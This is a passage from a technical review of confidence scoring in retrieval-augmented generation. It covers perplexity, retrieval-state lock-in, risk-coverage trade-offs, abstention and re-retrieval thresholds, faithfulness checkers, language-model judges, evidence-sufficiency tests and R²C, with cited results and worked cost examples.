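Ansari and Agrahari attribute the reversal to the model's own knowledge. Suppose the only passage for the earlier question about the Declaration of Independence leaves out the date. The model answers "4 July 1776" from memory with an average token probability of 0.98, which gives a perplexity of 1.02. For another question, the passage contains an unfamiliar name, and the model copies it with an average token probability of 0.7, which gives a perplexity of 1.43. Only the second answer has support in its passage, but the first has the lower perplexity. A second passage often supplies the missing fact, which makes an answer that departs from the passages less probable. Some refusals also contributed, because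 they repeated names from the question that the passage did not support.

The remembered date in this example is correct, so low perplexity can be a good sign of correctness and a bad sign of faithfulness for the same answer. An operator who only needs true answers may have less reason to worry about the reversal than one who must be able to cite a source.

The evidence for the reversal is limited. Only seven of the 100 Qwen answers were supported, so its AUROC of 0.200 depends on comparing the rest with those seven. The tests with two or more passages used separately drawn samples, so the number of passages may not explain the whole difference. When the researchers repeated the one-passage test with five random samples, perplexity did worse in settings with more unsupported answers (Spearman correlation −0.805). They warn that testing at a single retrieval depth can exaggerate or hide the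 problem. Adding passages also did not help equally in every setting. For Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, AUROC stayed between 0.62 and 0.66 with two to four passages.

On 875 human-labelled answers from RAGTruth, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.584. Adding other token-probability measures and the distance in meaning between the answer and the passages raised it to 0.643. Other models had written these answers, so perplexity did not measure the uncertainty of the models that made the errors. Still, the models made these errors in ordinary use, and both values are much lower than the 0.81 to 0.91 for inserted errors.

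### Retrieval-state lock-in

Methods such as semantic entropy treat agreement among sampled answers as a sign of confidence. But in most RAG systems, all the samples for a question use the same retrieved documents. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) uses the term "retrieval-state lock-in" for cases where the samples agree on a wrong answer because retrieval fails the same way every time.

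In one example, the question is which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The right answer is Seti I, but the retriever returned text mainly about Ramesses II, whose temple is next to Seti's, and all five sampled answers were "Ramesses II". When retrieval returns nothing useful each time, the model can also repeat a wrong answer from memory.

The probability of an answer in RAG is a sum over the sets of documents that the retriever might return:

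P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | question, documents) × P(documents | question)

If the retriever always returns the same documents, only one term remains. Suppose that with those documents the model answers "Ramesses II" 99% of the time. The probability that all samples give that answer is then 95% for five samples and 82% for 20. Drawing more samples measures more precisely how the model responds to these documents, but not whether they are the right ones.

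Julka therefore separates three objects of uncertainty:

- the answer state, meaning whether sampled answers agree;
- the evidence state, meaning whether the retrieved passages support the answer;
- the retrieval state, meaning whether the retriever found a usable connection between the question and the answer.

The retrieval state is easiest to inspect in a system that uses a knowledge graph, a network of entities and relations extracted from the documents. Julka's system records which entities it matched to the question and which paths it followed from them. In the Osireion example, a path in the graph led to Ramesses II, so the retrieval check gave no warning. Only the evidence check gave one, because the passages contradicted the answer.

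Julka estimated how common the problem is by having GPT-4o-mini answer each question five times and counting "silent errors", wrong answers on which all five samples agreed. Over six question sets, 42% of errors were silent with the knowledge graph and 59% with ordinary dense retrieval. For the graph system, the share ranged from 8% on clinical questions to 67% on biomedical yes/no/maybe questions, where samples can more easily agree by chance. On one set of multi-step questions with dense retrieval, 79% of errors were silent with five samples and 68% in a test with 20.

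These figures are upper limits on lock-in, because a model can repeat the same mistake despite having good documents, and an ambiguous question or a faulty reference answer can make a consistent right answer look wrong. Julka had retrieval records for 89 of the 141 silent errors with the graph system. The retriever had returned some material in all 89 cases, so empty retrieval cannot explain them, but this does not show that the material was wrong.

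In a stress test that removed the system's fallback methods, all 48 silent errors on clinical questions came from searches that found nothing usable. A score based on disagreement among samples had an AUROC of 0.233, so wrong answers usually varied less than right ones. This resembles the reversal of perplexity with one passage, since in both cases the model answered confidently from memory. When the search had found something, the same score had an AUROC of 0.79.

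A system can detect an empty search without a confidence score, but wrong, coherent documents are harder to detect. The graph-based check was near or below chance on three of the four sets of multi-step questions, with AUROCs between 0.38 and 0.54, because a wrong answer can also have a path leading to it. The evidence check compares the answer with the passages, so it can also miss an error that the passages contain. Julka tested only GPT-4o-mini, and newer models may make fewer silent errors.

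## Using a score to abstain, retrieve again or switch source

A confidence score makes a difference to users only if software acts on it. Usually, the system shows an answer if its score reaches a fixed threshold, and otherwise withholds it, retrieves more documents or takes an answer from another source. Whether this helps depends on how well the score ranks answers, and just as much on how much harm mistakes do and how good the alternative is.

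### Coverage, risk and cost

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if the score ranks answers well. The standard way to show this trade-off is a risk-coverage curve, which plots risk against coverage for every possible threshold. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes this curve and is one of many works that use it.

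Suppose a help desk's system answers 1,000 questions and gets 80% of them right. The answers are sorted by score and split into five groups of 200. From the highest-scored group to the lowest, the share of correct answers is 92%, 88%, 84%, 76% and 60%. The score is weak, with a correlation with correctness of about 0.28 and an AUROC of 0.69. When the system withholds an answer, a member of staff handles the question, which costs €5. The table shows the total cost if a wrong answer costs €10, €25 or €40.

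| Coverage | Wrong answers shown | Selective risk | €10 per error | €25 per error | €40 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 20% | €2,000 | €5,000 | €8,000 |
| 80% | 120 | 15% | €2,200 | €4,000 | €5,800 |
| 60% | 72 | 12% | €2,720 | €3,800 | €4,880 |
| 40% | 40 | 10% | €3,400 | €4,000 | €4,600 |
| 20% | 16 | 8% | €4,160 | €4,400 | €4,640 |
| 0% | 0 | none | €5,000 | €5,000 | €5,000 |

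Showing an answer pays if its chance of being right is higher than

1 − (cost of no answer / cost of a wrong answer)

which is 50% for errors that cost €10, 80% for €25 and 87.5% for €40. An operator needs calibrated scores to apply this formula directly. With enough labelled answers, it is simpler to calculate a table like this one and pick the cheapest row.

At €25 per error, using the best threshold costs €3,800, compared with €5,000 for either showing every answer or sending everything to staff. A score that explains only 8% of the variance in correctness can therefore save 24%. At €10, the best policy is to show every answer and ignore the score. At €40, the best threshold is only 8% cheaper than sending everything to staff, and at €100 no threshold is cheaper. A weak score is most useful when showing everything and sending everything to staff cost about the same, and may be worthless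 when one is clearly better.

### Summarising the curve in one number

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverage levels:

AURC = (1/N) × Σ R(i)

where R(i) is the error rate among the i highest-scored answers and N is the number of answers. Over the five coverage levels in the example, the average is 13%, compared with 20% for a useless score.

AURC depends on the overall error rate and the range of coverage, so values from different tests are hard to compare. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) discusses a published test with 300 problems, of which the model solved 63%. On that test, a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 0.01 if measured only up to 73.7% coverage, but about 0.08 over the full curve. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) uses excess AURC, which subtracts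 the AURC of a perfect ranking.

Even after subtracting it, an error near the top of the ranking raises the risk at almost every coverage level, so a few such errors can account for most of the area. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) gives an example in which AURC improves although accuracy and AUROC both get worse. It proposes dividing the number of wrong answers shown by the number of all questions, not just the answered ones. At 60% coverage in the help-desk example, this gives 7.2% instead of 12%.

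Both versions treat all errors alike. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same risk at every coverage level and still differ in usefulness. For example, one system might show a wrong medicine dose and withhold a wrong opening time, while the other does the reverse. An operator who knows how much harm each error does should compare systems by total harm at the thresholds they would use.

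### When always retrieving is almost unbeatable

A system can also use a threshold to choose between sources, for example by giving the closed-book answer when the model is confident and a retrieval-augmented answer otherwise. In *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA*, Lee, Sung and colleagues (2026) tested this and a second use, choosing questions for further training. They set the pass criteria before running the experiments, and neither use met them.

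The tests covered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, after an attempt to fine-tune them on scientific and technical documents (SciTech) or encyclopedia articles (WikiGen). Fine-tuning raised closed-book F1 by at most 0.03, and a safeguard undid it entirely in two of the five combinations of model and corpus. The confidence score was the length-normalised token probability of the closed-book answer. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, and the lowest token probability, entropy and the gap between the two most likely tokens did about as well.

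For Llama's answers to 2,860 questions from both corpora, accuracy rose from 1.0% in the lowest tenth of scores to 24.1% in the highest. The correlation between score and correctness was 0.21. Average confidence was 0.65, although only 7.3% of the answers were right.

However, the model generated the SciTech half of these answers with a faulty prompt template. It did not stop when it should have, and its median answer was 45 words long, compared with about two for the reference answers. Lee and colleagues regard that half as superseded. With a corrected template, the correlation on SciTech fell from 0.120 to 0.088 and AUROC from 0.649 to 0.602, so the fault had made the score look slightly better than it was.

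### Confidence as a trigger for training

The training method looked for questions on which the model was unsure without documents but gave a well-grounded answer with them. It selected 32 questions by combining the model's closed-book confidence, the difference between its answers with and without documents, and the similarity of the retrieval-augmented answer to its passages. It then trained the model to answer from memory as it had with the passages.

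To pass, the trained model had to beat both the original model and one trained on 32 random questions. None of the four models passed the comparison with random questions, and only Qwen passed the one with the original. All the differences in F1 were below 0.01. With the corrected template, Llama beat the random selection but did not reliably beat the original model, so it still failed. Applying the method in reverse, by using confident closed-book answers to reorder the retrieved passages, moved the right passages down the list for all four models.

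The confidence score may not have caused these failures, since the training step was small and could have failed for other reasons. Ten times as much training made Llama worse, whether the questions were selected or random. A more direct test removed confidence from the selection rule, which caused no statistically detectable loss in nine runs with three models. For Gemma, the rule passed both comparisons without confidence and failed both with it.

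### Confidence as a router

The routing test used only Llama. The router compared the rank of the closed-book confidence score, after a fixed penalty for the corpus, with the rank of the similarity between the retrieval-augmented answer and its passages. It chose the source with the higher value and gave no answer if both were low.

The router passed two of four criteria. Lee and colleagues had first counted three, then found an error in their evaluation code. On SciTech, the router answered 81% of the questions and got 72.5% of those right. It would have got only 51.1% of the declined questions right, so it did tend to abstain on harder questions. But always retrieving got 80.6% right while answering every question. On WikiGen, the router answered 76% of the questions and got 77.2% of those right, while always retrieving got 81.4% of all questions right. Correcting the template lowered the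 SciTech accuracies but did not change the verdicts.

The next table shows why even a much better router could have gained little. The last column counts a question as right if either source answers it correctly.

| Model | Closed-book | Always retrieve | Perfect choice of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 80.9% | 81.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.9% | 84.9% | 85.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.1% | 84.8% | 85.1% |
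| Mistral 7B | 5.8% | 73.5% | 74.0% |

Always retrieving reached 99.3% to 99.8% of the accuracy possible with a perfect router, because only 5 to 14 of the 2,860 questions had a right closed-book answer and a wrong retrieval-augmented one. The possible gain from routing was hardly larger where retrieval failed. On 183 SciTech questions for which the right passage was not among the top four, always retrieving was right on 22.4% and a perfect router would have been right on 23.0%.

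### How the grading rule affected the results

The figures in the table count an answer as right if it contains the reference answer. When Lee and colleagues used exact match or an F1 threshold instead, always retrieving reached between 92.4% and 99.5% of the best possible accuracy. The lowest value was for Gemma with an F1 threshold of 0.5, where a perfect router could have raised accuracy from 40.8% to 44.2%. The confidence score was too weak to achieve any of that gain, even with the best threshold chosen in hindsight.

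The pass-or-fail verdicts were the same under both grading rules, but some of the explanations for them depended on the rule. The training method selected significantly more of its intended questions than chance in all five combinations of model and corpus when graded by containment, but in only one with an F1 threshold of 0.3. The AUROC of the confidence score also fell, to between 0.55 and 0.72. The faulty template caused the largest discrepancy, on SciTech, where 81% of Llama's long retrieval-augmented answers were correct by containment but only 5% by F1.

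Lee and colleagues' setting strongly favoured retrieval, because GPT-5.5 had written each question from a passage in the corpus and the models knew very few of the answers. In the test by Xie and colleagues, Qwen3 4B answered 54% of TriviaQA questions without passages, so a router may help more there. Lee and colleagues did not test whether token probabilities can show which retrieval-augmented answers to withhold. They advise measuring the gap between the best single source and a perfect choice of source before building a router.

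### Withholding answers with low scores

Some studies report that abstention works well. *AB-RAG* (Kamthan, 2026) describes a system that starts with five passages and adds five more, up to twice, if its confidence score is below 0.6. The score weights the model's certainty at 0.7, the spread of the retrieval scores at 0.25, and the similarity between answer and passages at 0.05. For Qwen, certainty is the average token probability; for Llama and Claude Haiku, it is the share of three sampled answers that agree. The table shows exact match for the final answers to 200 questions in each test.

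| Model and questions | Score of 0.6 or more | Score below 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, HotpotQA | 34.7% of 199 | 0% of 1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HotpotQA | 51.6% of 155 | 22.2% of 45 |
| Claude Haiku, HotpotQA | 36.5% of 181 | 0% of 19 |
| Claude Haiku, TriviaQA | 57.6% of 139 | 0% of 61 |

The lower group in the TriviaQA result had 61 answers, so the result is not due to a small sample. If the system had withheld those answers, it would have lost none that exact match counted as right, but 42% of the answers it still showed would have been wrong by the same rule.

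Grading by exact match may exaggerate how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. Kamthan notes that it marked "Wichita, Kansas" wrong when the reference answer was "Wichita". If the system also treats these as different answers when it compares samples, variation in wording lowers both the confidence score and the grade, even when every sample is right. Regrading the 61 answers with a language-model judge would show how many were really wrong.

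The result is also weak evidence about internal signals, because only Qwen's score used token probabilities, and only one of its answers fell below the threshold. For the other two models, an answer could in effect pass the threshold only if all three samples agreed, because with the published weights an answer on which only two agree can score at most 0.58. The extra signals did not seem to improve ranking either, since certainty alone had a higher AUROC than the combined score in all four tests (for example, 0.776 against 0.733 for Claude on TriviaQA).

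### Gaps between retrieval scores

Holdcroft and colleagues studied abstention based on the retriever's scores, which are available before the model writes anything. Some widely used RAG software filters documents by a fixed similarity threshold. An alternative, similar to NQC, is to use the gap between the scores of the first and 25th documents. On BRIGHT, a collection of questions that need reasoning, they tested how well the top score and this gap predicted whether each of 11 retrievers had found a relevant document. The AUROC was 0.52 to 0.61 for the top score and 0.61 to 0.65 for the gap.

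Qwen3.6 27B then used the top five documents to answer 1,384 questions, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The test covered 11 retrievers according to the text, but the detailed results list 14. The table shows average accuracy when the system answers only the highest-scored questions.

| Signal | 10% coverage | 25% coverage | 50% coverage | 100% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | 65.8% | 65.6% | 64.5% | 63.5% |
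| Gap between scores | 74.1% | 71.0% | 68.8% | 63.5% |

The top score was almost useless, and with one retriever it was harmful. For the retriever Qwen2 at 10% coverage, accuracy was 39.1% with the top score and 76.8% with the gap. At this coverage, the gap was better for 12 of the 14 retrievers.

The gap was still a weak signal, with an average AUROC of 0.573 for answer correctness, compared with 0.513 for the top score. At 50% coverage, about 58% of the withheld answers would have been right. If the only options are to show all the answers, the better half or none, showing half is the best choice only when a wrong answer is between about 2.4 and 3.2 times as bad as no answer. But the gap requires no extra computation, so it is a sensible replacement in a system that already uses the top score.

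### Retrieving again

Deciding whether to retrieve more is harder to evaluate than abstention, because new documents change both the answer and its score. *When to Trust LLMs* (Tao, Yao and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt, trained models to state higher confidence for better answers and used that confidence to decide when to retrieve. On TruthfulQA, the correlation between stated confidence and accuracy was still only 0.10 to 0.15 for three of the four models, and 0.40 for the other.

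Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, proposes a fairer way to compare confidence-gated systems. For each question, Chhikara prepared three batches of passages and recorded the model's answer and stated confidence before retrieval and after each batch, then replayed different decision rules on the same recordings. Because the answers and passages are identical, any difference in the results must come from the rule.

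The experiment compared raw confidence with confidence recalibrated on answers given before retrieval. With either score, the system answered once confidence reached 0.7 and otherwise retrieved another batch. If confidence was still below 0.7 after three batches, it gave no answer. The table shows the results for GPT-OSS-120B, alongside those for a system that always retrieves three batches.

| Questions | Rule | Right, of all questions | Right, of those answered | Coverage | Average retrievals |
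|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Raw confidence | 70.7% | 70.9% | 99.6% | 0.44 |
| HotpotQA | Recalibrated | 78.7% | 89.0% | 88.5% | 1.43 |
| HotpotQA | Always three | 89.3% | 89.3% | 100% | 3 |
| MuSiQue | Raw confidence | 45.6% | 49.9% | 91.4% | 1.16 |
| MuSiQue | Recalibrated | 28.9% | 80.3% | 36.0% | 2.59 |
| MuSiQue | Always three | 61.7% | 61.7% | 100% | 3 |

On MuSiQue, recalibration raised accuracy on answered questions from 49.9% to 80.3%, but the system answered far fewer questions, got fewer right in total and retrieved more than twice as often. Reporting only accuracy on answered questions would therefore make recalibration look like a large success. The result was more extreme for Mistral Small 4. With recalibrated confidence, it used 2.92 retrievals per MuSiQue question and answered only 3.3% of all questions correctly, compared with 54.9% when it always retrieved three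 batches and answered.

One reason is that the recalibration was based on answers given without documents, and such a correction can be too severe once the model has good evidence. The recalibration reduced calibration error after one or two batches, but after three it increased the error for all three models tested, from 15.4 to 23.0 percentage points for Mistral.

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score would be an incomplete guide to when to retrieve again, because it estimates whether the current answer is right, while the decision depends on whether more documents would improve it. A low-scored answer may stay wrong because the corpus lacks the fact, and a moderately confident one may need only one more passage. On average, another batch of documents corrected a wrong answer in 17.7% of cases and made a right one wrong in 3.6%, but these averages do not show which questions would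 benefit.

The prepared batches included passages known to support the answer, so always retrieving probably looks better here than it would with a real search engine. Comparison with a fixed amount of retrieval still helps in interpreting AB-RAG's results. On TriviaQA, AB-RAG raised Claude's exact match from 35.5% to 40.0%, using an average of 1.81 retrieval rounds. With a threshold of 0.9, it averaged 2.88 of the three possible rounds and also reached 40.0%. The confidence score therefore reduced the amount of retrieval, but the gain in accuracy probably came from the additional passages.

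### When a threshold stops working

A threshold fitted on one set of answers can give a different error rate on another. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* measures this with target calibration error, the average gap between the target error rate and the actual rate on new questions.

The same threshold can give different error rates with different models. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) applied the same thresholds to a RAG system with four models. At a threshold of 0.15, the system answered 79.2% of questions with Llama 3.1 8B and got 24.0% of those wrong. With Qwen2.5 3B, it answered 76.1% and got 27.7% wrong. Bringing Qwen's error rate down to about 24% required a threshold of 0.25, which reduced coverage to 71.2%.

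Harder questions can have a much larger effect. In Chhikara's test, Mistral's raw confidence reached 0.7 for nearly every question in both HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Of the questions it answered, it got 42.1% right on HotpotQA but only 15.9% on MuSiQue, and coverage did not reveal the difference.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) points out that using a threshold fitted on one question set on another changes where the cut falls but leaves the order of the answers the same. A new threshold can therefore solve the problem if the score still ranks answers well. But the score that ranks best can differ between corpora. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) compared three scores for separating answerable from unanswerable questions. On SQuAD, a question-answering model trained on SQuAD had the best AUROC, at 0.86, and a relevance model trained on MS MARCO had 0.63. On MS MARCO, the relevance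 model was best, at 0.83, and the question-answering model had 0.70.

If the language model decides whether to abstain, its decision can also vary with the retriever and the wording of the question. *DeclineCraft* (2026) measured how often models declined questions that they should not answer. Command A declined 77.3% of them when BM25 supplied the passages and 68.3% with a dense retriever. Removing a short scenario from the start of each question raised the average rate for ten models from 50.9% to 57.4%.

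A percentile threshold, such as one that always withholds the lowest-scored 40% of answers, keeps coverage steady if the scale of the scores changes, but the error rate can still change. If new products made every group of answers in the help-desk example 10 percentage points less accurate, the system would still answer 60% of questions, but its error rate would rise from 12% to 22%. Methods that attach a statistical guarantee to a threshold have a similar weakness, because they generally assume that new questions resemble the labelled ones.

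The only direct way to check the error rate of the answers a system shows is to grade a fresh sample of them. If the true error rate is 12%, a sample of 200 answers gives an estimate with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a rise to 22%, but not a rise to 15%.

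## Other ways to assess a retrieval-augmented answer

Grading a fresh sample shows how many of a system's answers are wrong, but an operator also needs to know which ones. Internal confidence scores are one way to find them. Other methods compare the answer with the retrieved passages, have a second language model grade it, test whether the passages contain enough evidence, or repeat the search to see whether the answer changes. Conformal prediction instead turns a score into a threshold with a statistical guarantee.

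### Checking the answer against its passages

A faithfulness checker is a separate model that takes the passages and the finished answer and estimates whether the passages support the answer. It needs no access to the model that wrote the answer. The simplest checkers are entailment models, which classify whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. MiniCheck, which the axiom-based correction used to measure support, is a larger model. LettuceDetect scores every token of the answer, so it can highlight unsupported words.

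The usual test is RAGTruth, for which human annotators marked the unsupported words in answers from six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Published results are hard to compare because the systems differ in training data, settings and metrics, as *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out. In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) ran several methods on the same four sets of answers. The table shows the AUROC for detecting answers with unsupported content. An asterisk means the method's training data came from the same set.

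| Method | RAGTruth | RAGognize | HaluEval | HDM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| MiniCheck | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.92* | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| RAGognizer | 0.87 | 0.95* | 0.90 | 0.73 |

LettuceDetect was the best method on RAGTruth but did worse than MiniCheck on the other three sets. A good result on RAGTruth is therefore weak evidence that a checker will work on an operator's own documents.

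The last two rows are internal signals. RAGognizer is a classifier on the hidden states of Qwen3 4B, trained together with that model, and it had the best average. Semantic entropy, which needs no labelled data, did worse than MiniCheck on three of the four sets, though most of its results come from small samples. In these results, training on labelled examples of unsupported text seems to matter more than whether a method is internal or external.

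As in the tests of perplexity, artificial errors make detection look much easier than it is. GPT-3.5 wrote HaluEval's wrong answers on request. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral 7B to detect unfaithful answers and scored it by answer instead of by word. Its F1 was 0.996 on HaluEval but only 0.671 on RAGTruth. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) reports the same contrast for classifiers on hidden states, with an AUROC of almost 1 on HaluEval and 0.814 to 0.837 on RAGTruth. Model size made little difference in that test, although the largest of the seven models was eighteen times the size of the smallest.

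Chen and colleagues also built a harder test, TRIVIA+, with 3,224 human-labelled answers and much longer passages. The best detector was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a fixed prompt, at an F1 of 0.694. It caught 82% of the unfaithful answers, but 40% of the answers it flagged were faithful. Flagging every answer would have given an F1 of about 0.52. All the detectors did worse on passages of more than 5,000 characters. Claude's F1 fell from 0.71 on the shortest passages to 0.62 on these, and the fine-tuned detector's fell from 0.73 to 0.50. ReDeEP, which uses attention weights and feed-forward updates, could not process 14% to 22% of the answers because their passages were too long.

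The human labels are also incomplete. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that a second annotation of 408 RAGTruth examples raised the number of marked errors from 86 to 865. Some of the increase may come from stricter or finer marking, but some detections counted as false alarms under the original labels must have been real errors.

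A checker treats the retrieved passages as true, so it will approve a date copied from a misprint and flag a correct date that came from the model's training.

### Language models as graders

A language model can judge faithfulness from the passages alone, but it normally needs a reference answer to judge correctness. Only test questions have reference answers, so language-model judges are most useful for comparing systems before an operator chooses one.

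In the LiveRAG challenge at the 2025 SIGIR conference, 25 teams answered 500 questions within two hours, all using the model Falcon3 10B to write the answers (Carmel, Filice and colleagues, 2025, in *SIGIR 2025*). Claude 3.5 Sonnet split each reference answer into claims and checked how many of them the team's answer contained. It also checked what share of the team's own claims addressed the question. The correctness score was the harmonic mean of the two results. A separate faithfulness score measured how well the retrieved passages supported the answer.

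Human annotators then graded the 13 leading teams on 105 shared questions for coverage of the reference, relevance to the question and general quality. The organisers combined these grades by awarding points for each team's rank on every question. The Pearson correlation between the teams' automatic correctness scores and their combined human scores was 0.88.

Most of that correlation comes from a gap between the top four teams, which were the same under both methods, and the other nine. Among those nine, the published scores give a correlation of only about 0.47, although nine teams are too few for a precise estimate. The annotators did not grade faithfulness, so the 0.88 provides no evidence about the automatic faithfulness scores.

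A high correlation between team averages is also weak evidence that a judge grades single answers well. As with bin averages, averaging over many questions removes most of the disagreement. Suppose the true quality of teams varies with a standard deviation of 0.15. Around each team's average, human and automatic grades of single answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.45, and these variations are unrelated to each other. The correlation between the two grades of a single answer is then

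0.15² / (0.15² + 0.45²) = 0.10

For team averages over 105 questions, it is

0.15² / (0.15² + 0.45²/105) = 0.92

This judge would rank the teams well, yet within any one team its grades would tell an operator nothing about which answers were good.

Automatic and human grading agree much more closely on the overall ranking of systems than on their ranking for a single topic. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) tested graders that list the facts a good answer should contain and count how many each answer includes. Automatic and human grading agreed well on the overall ranking, and *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) cites Kendall correlations of 0.727 to 0.901 for such rankings. When *The Great Nugget Recall* compared the systems one topic at a time, the average correlation was only 0.360 to 0.539. If there are no ties, the two kinds of grading put 68% to 77% of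 pairs of answers in the same order at those correlations.

A direct test of an automated judge compares its verdicts on single answers with those of human assessors and corrects for chance agreement. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* reports that its judge agreed with human assessors on 86.7% of answers, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.50. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 73% agreement, because one verdict was much more common than the others. *Judge's Verdict* uses the agreement between human annotators, a kappa of 0.801, as the standard for a judge. It measures kappa as well as correlation because a judge's scores can correlate perfectly with human scores even if the judge always grades too generously.

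Using a language model to label the test answers can hide a detector's mistakes. Chen and colleagues gave their Claude-based detector three worked examples in its prompt and tested it on TRIVIA+ with two sets of labels. Its F1 was 0.929 with labels from a language model and 0.692 with human labels. The detector and the labelling model probably made many of the same mistakes, and the test counted them as correct. Human annotators also made mistakes, even after two rounds of training. Individuals were right about 77% of the time and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time, so the researchers collected up to six labels per sentence.

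### Testing whether the passages are sufficient

A passage can be relevant without containing enough evidence. To show that a film's director was born in Vienna, for example, a system may need one passage that names the director and another that gives the birthplace. If the second is missing, a sufficiency test should warn the operator, even if the first matches the question perfectly.

The simplest way to check whether the documents are sufficient to answer the question is to prompt a judge model. The prompt in *The RAT* (2026) gives the judge the question and the documents and asks for a "Yes" or "No". The judge does not see the answer, so this check can run before the system writes one, but it cannot detect when the system misreads good evidence.

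The system in *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) compares each passage with both the question and the answer, and estimates the probabilities that the passage supports the answer, contradicts it or does neither. A second classifier combines features such as the strongest support, the strongest contradiction and the disagreement between passages to label the evidence as supporting the answer, refuting it or insufficient. Using only the highest support from any one passage would fail in the film example, because the passage naming the director might look convincing on its own.

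The researchers built a test of 4,026 examples from HotpotQA questions. In some, they removed a necessary passage or replaced the evidence with text on the same topic, and in others, they changed the answer so that the evidence contradicted it. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels.

| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Word overlap only | 0.610 |
| Average of the passage scores | 0.652 |
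| GPT-4o as judge, on a sample | 0.728 |
| One classifier that processes all passages together | 0.889 |
| SURE-RAG | 0.895 |

Processing the passages together worked almost as well as SURE-RAG, so the main benefit comes from assessing the evidence as a whole. The artificial test also helped SURE-RAG somewhat, because the retrieval scores partly reflected how the researchers had built the examples. Without those scores, SURE-RAG's macro-F1 fell to 0.837.

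When used to decide which answers to withhold, SURE-RAG helped mainly at low coverage. When the system showed only the 30% of answers with the highest SURE-RAG scores, 16% of them lacked support, compared with 26% when it ranked answers by their average passage score. At 70% coverage, more than half of the answers shown were unsupported with either method. SURE-RAG's results imply that nearly all the supported answers had already been shown at 50% coverage, so few were left to add.

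The advantage did not carry over to HaluBench, which has longer and more natural answers. SURE-RAG's F1 for detecting bad answers there was 0.33, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4o. Qiu and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the different subject matter and labels that do not separate missing evidence from contradictory evidence. Operators should therefore test a sufficiency classifier on real answers from their own system before relying on it.

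Even a perfect sufficiency test would miss false evidence, because passages can contain enough information to answer a question and still be wrong. It would also reject correct answers that the model knew from training if the passages didn't contain enough information.

A related method, by Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata, predicts how useful each passage will be to the answering model. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi, 2026) notes that this method applies only to systems that retrieve documents once. Many newer systems search several times and reason between searches, so an early mistake can affect every later step.

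### Agreement across altered runs

For these systems, Soudani and colleagues developed Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning Consistency, or R²C, which measures whether an answer survives changes to the process that produced it:

1. The system answers the question normally and stores its reasoning steps, search queries and final answer.
2. For each further run, a program picks one of three changes at random. It can rephrase a search query, tell the model to treat the earlier passages as unhelpful and search again, or have the model check its final answer against a summary of the evidence.
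3. The system continues from the changed step until it reaches an answer.
4. The confidence score is the share of these new answers that match the original one.

If eight of ten altered runs give the original answer, the score is 0.8. In ordinary RAG sampling, every sample can rely on the same documents, a problem called retrieval-state lock-in. R²C reduces this by changing the searches. It retrieved an average of 24.7 different documents per question, compared with 15.4 for ten independent runs without deliberate changes.

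The researchers tested five systems on 500 questions each from PopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, with Qwen2.5 7B as the language model in the main test. They graded the answers by exact match.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| R²C | 0.820 |
| Probability the model gives to its answer being true | 0.767 |
| Restarting from a random step, without other changes | 0.765 |
| Agreement among independent runs | 0.743 |
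| Semantic entropy | 0.575 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.488 |

Soudani and colleagues attribute the poor results of the two entropy measures to their reliance on token probabilities. But the second-best method also uses a token probability, taken when the model is asked whether its answer is true. Which tokens are scored may matter more than the use of token probabilities itself, since the wording of a true-or-false reply doesn't vary.

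R²C takes a lot of computation because every altered run involves more searching and writing. With three runs and about 700 generated tokens, it reached an AUROC of about 0.77, roughly what the other run-based methods achieved with ten runs and 1,700 tokens. The runs are independent, so a system can do them in parallel.

With R²C, the systems correctly decided whether to answer in 80.3% of cases, compared with 75.4% for the next-best method. These figures are less impressive given how often the systems' answers were wrong. Their exact-match scores imply that always abstaining would have been right in about 72% of cases. On MuSiQue, R²C and always abstaining both reached about 87%.

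R²C cannot detect an error that persists through every change. If all the searches lead to pages with the same false claim, or if the model has a firm misconception, the runs will agree on a wrong answer. Soudani and colleagues tested only short answers, which are much easier to match than long ones.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *URAG* applies it to multiple-choice questions. The model assigns each option c a probability p(c), and the nonconformity score

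s(c) = 1 − p(c)

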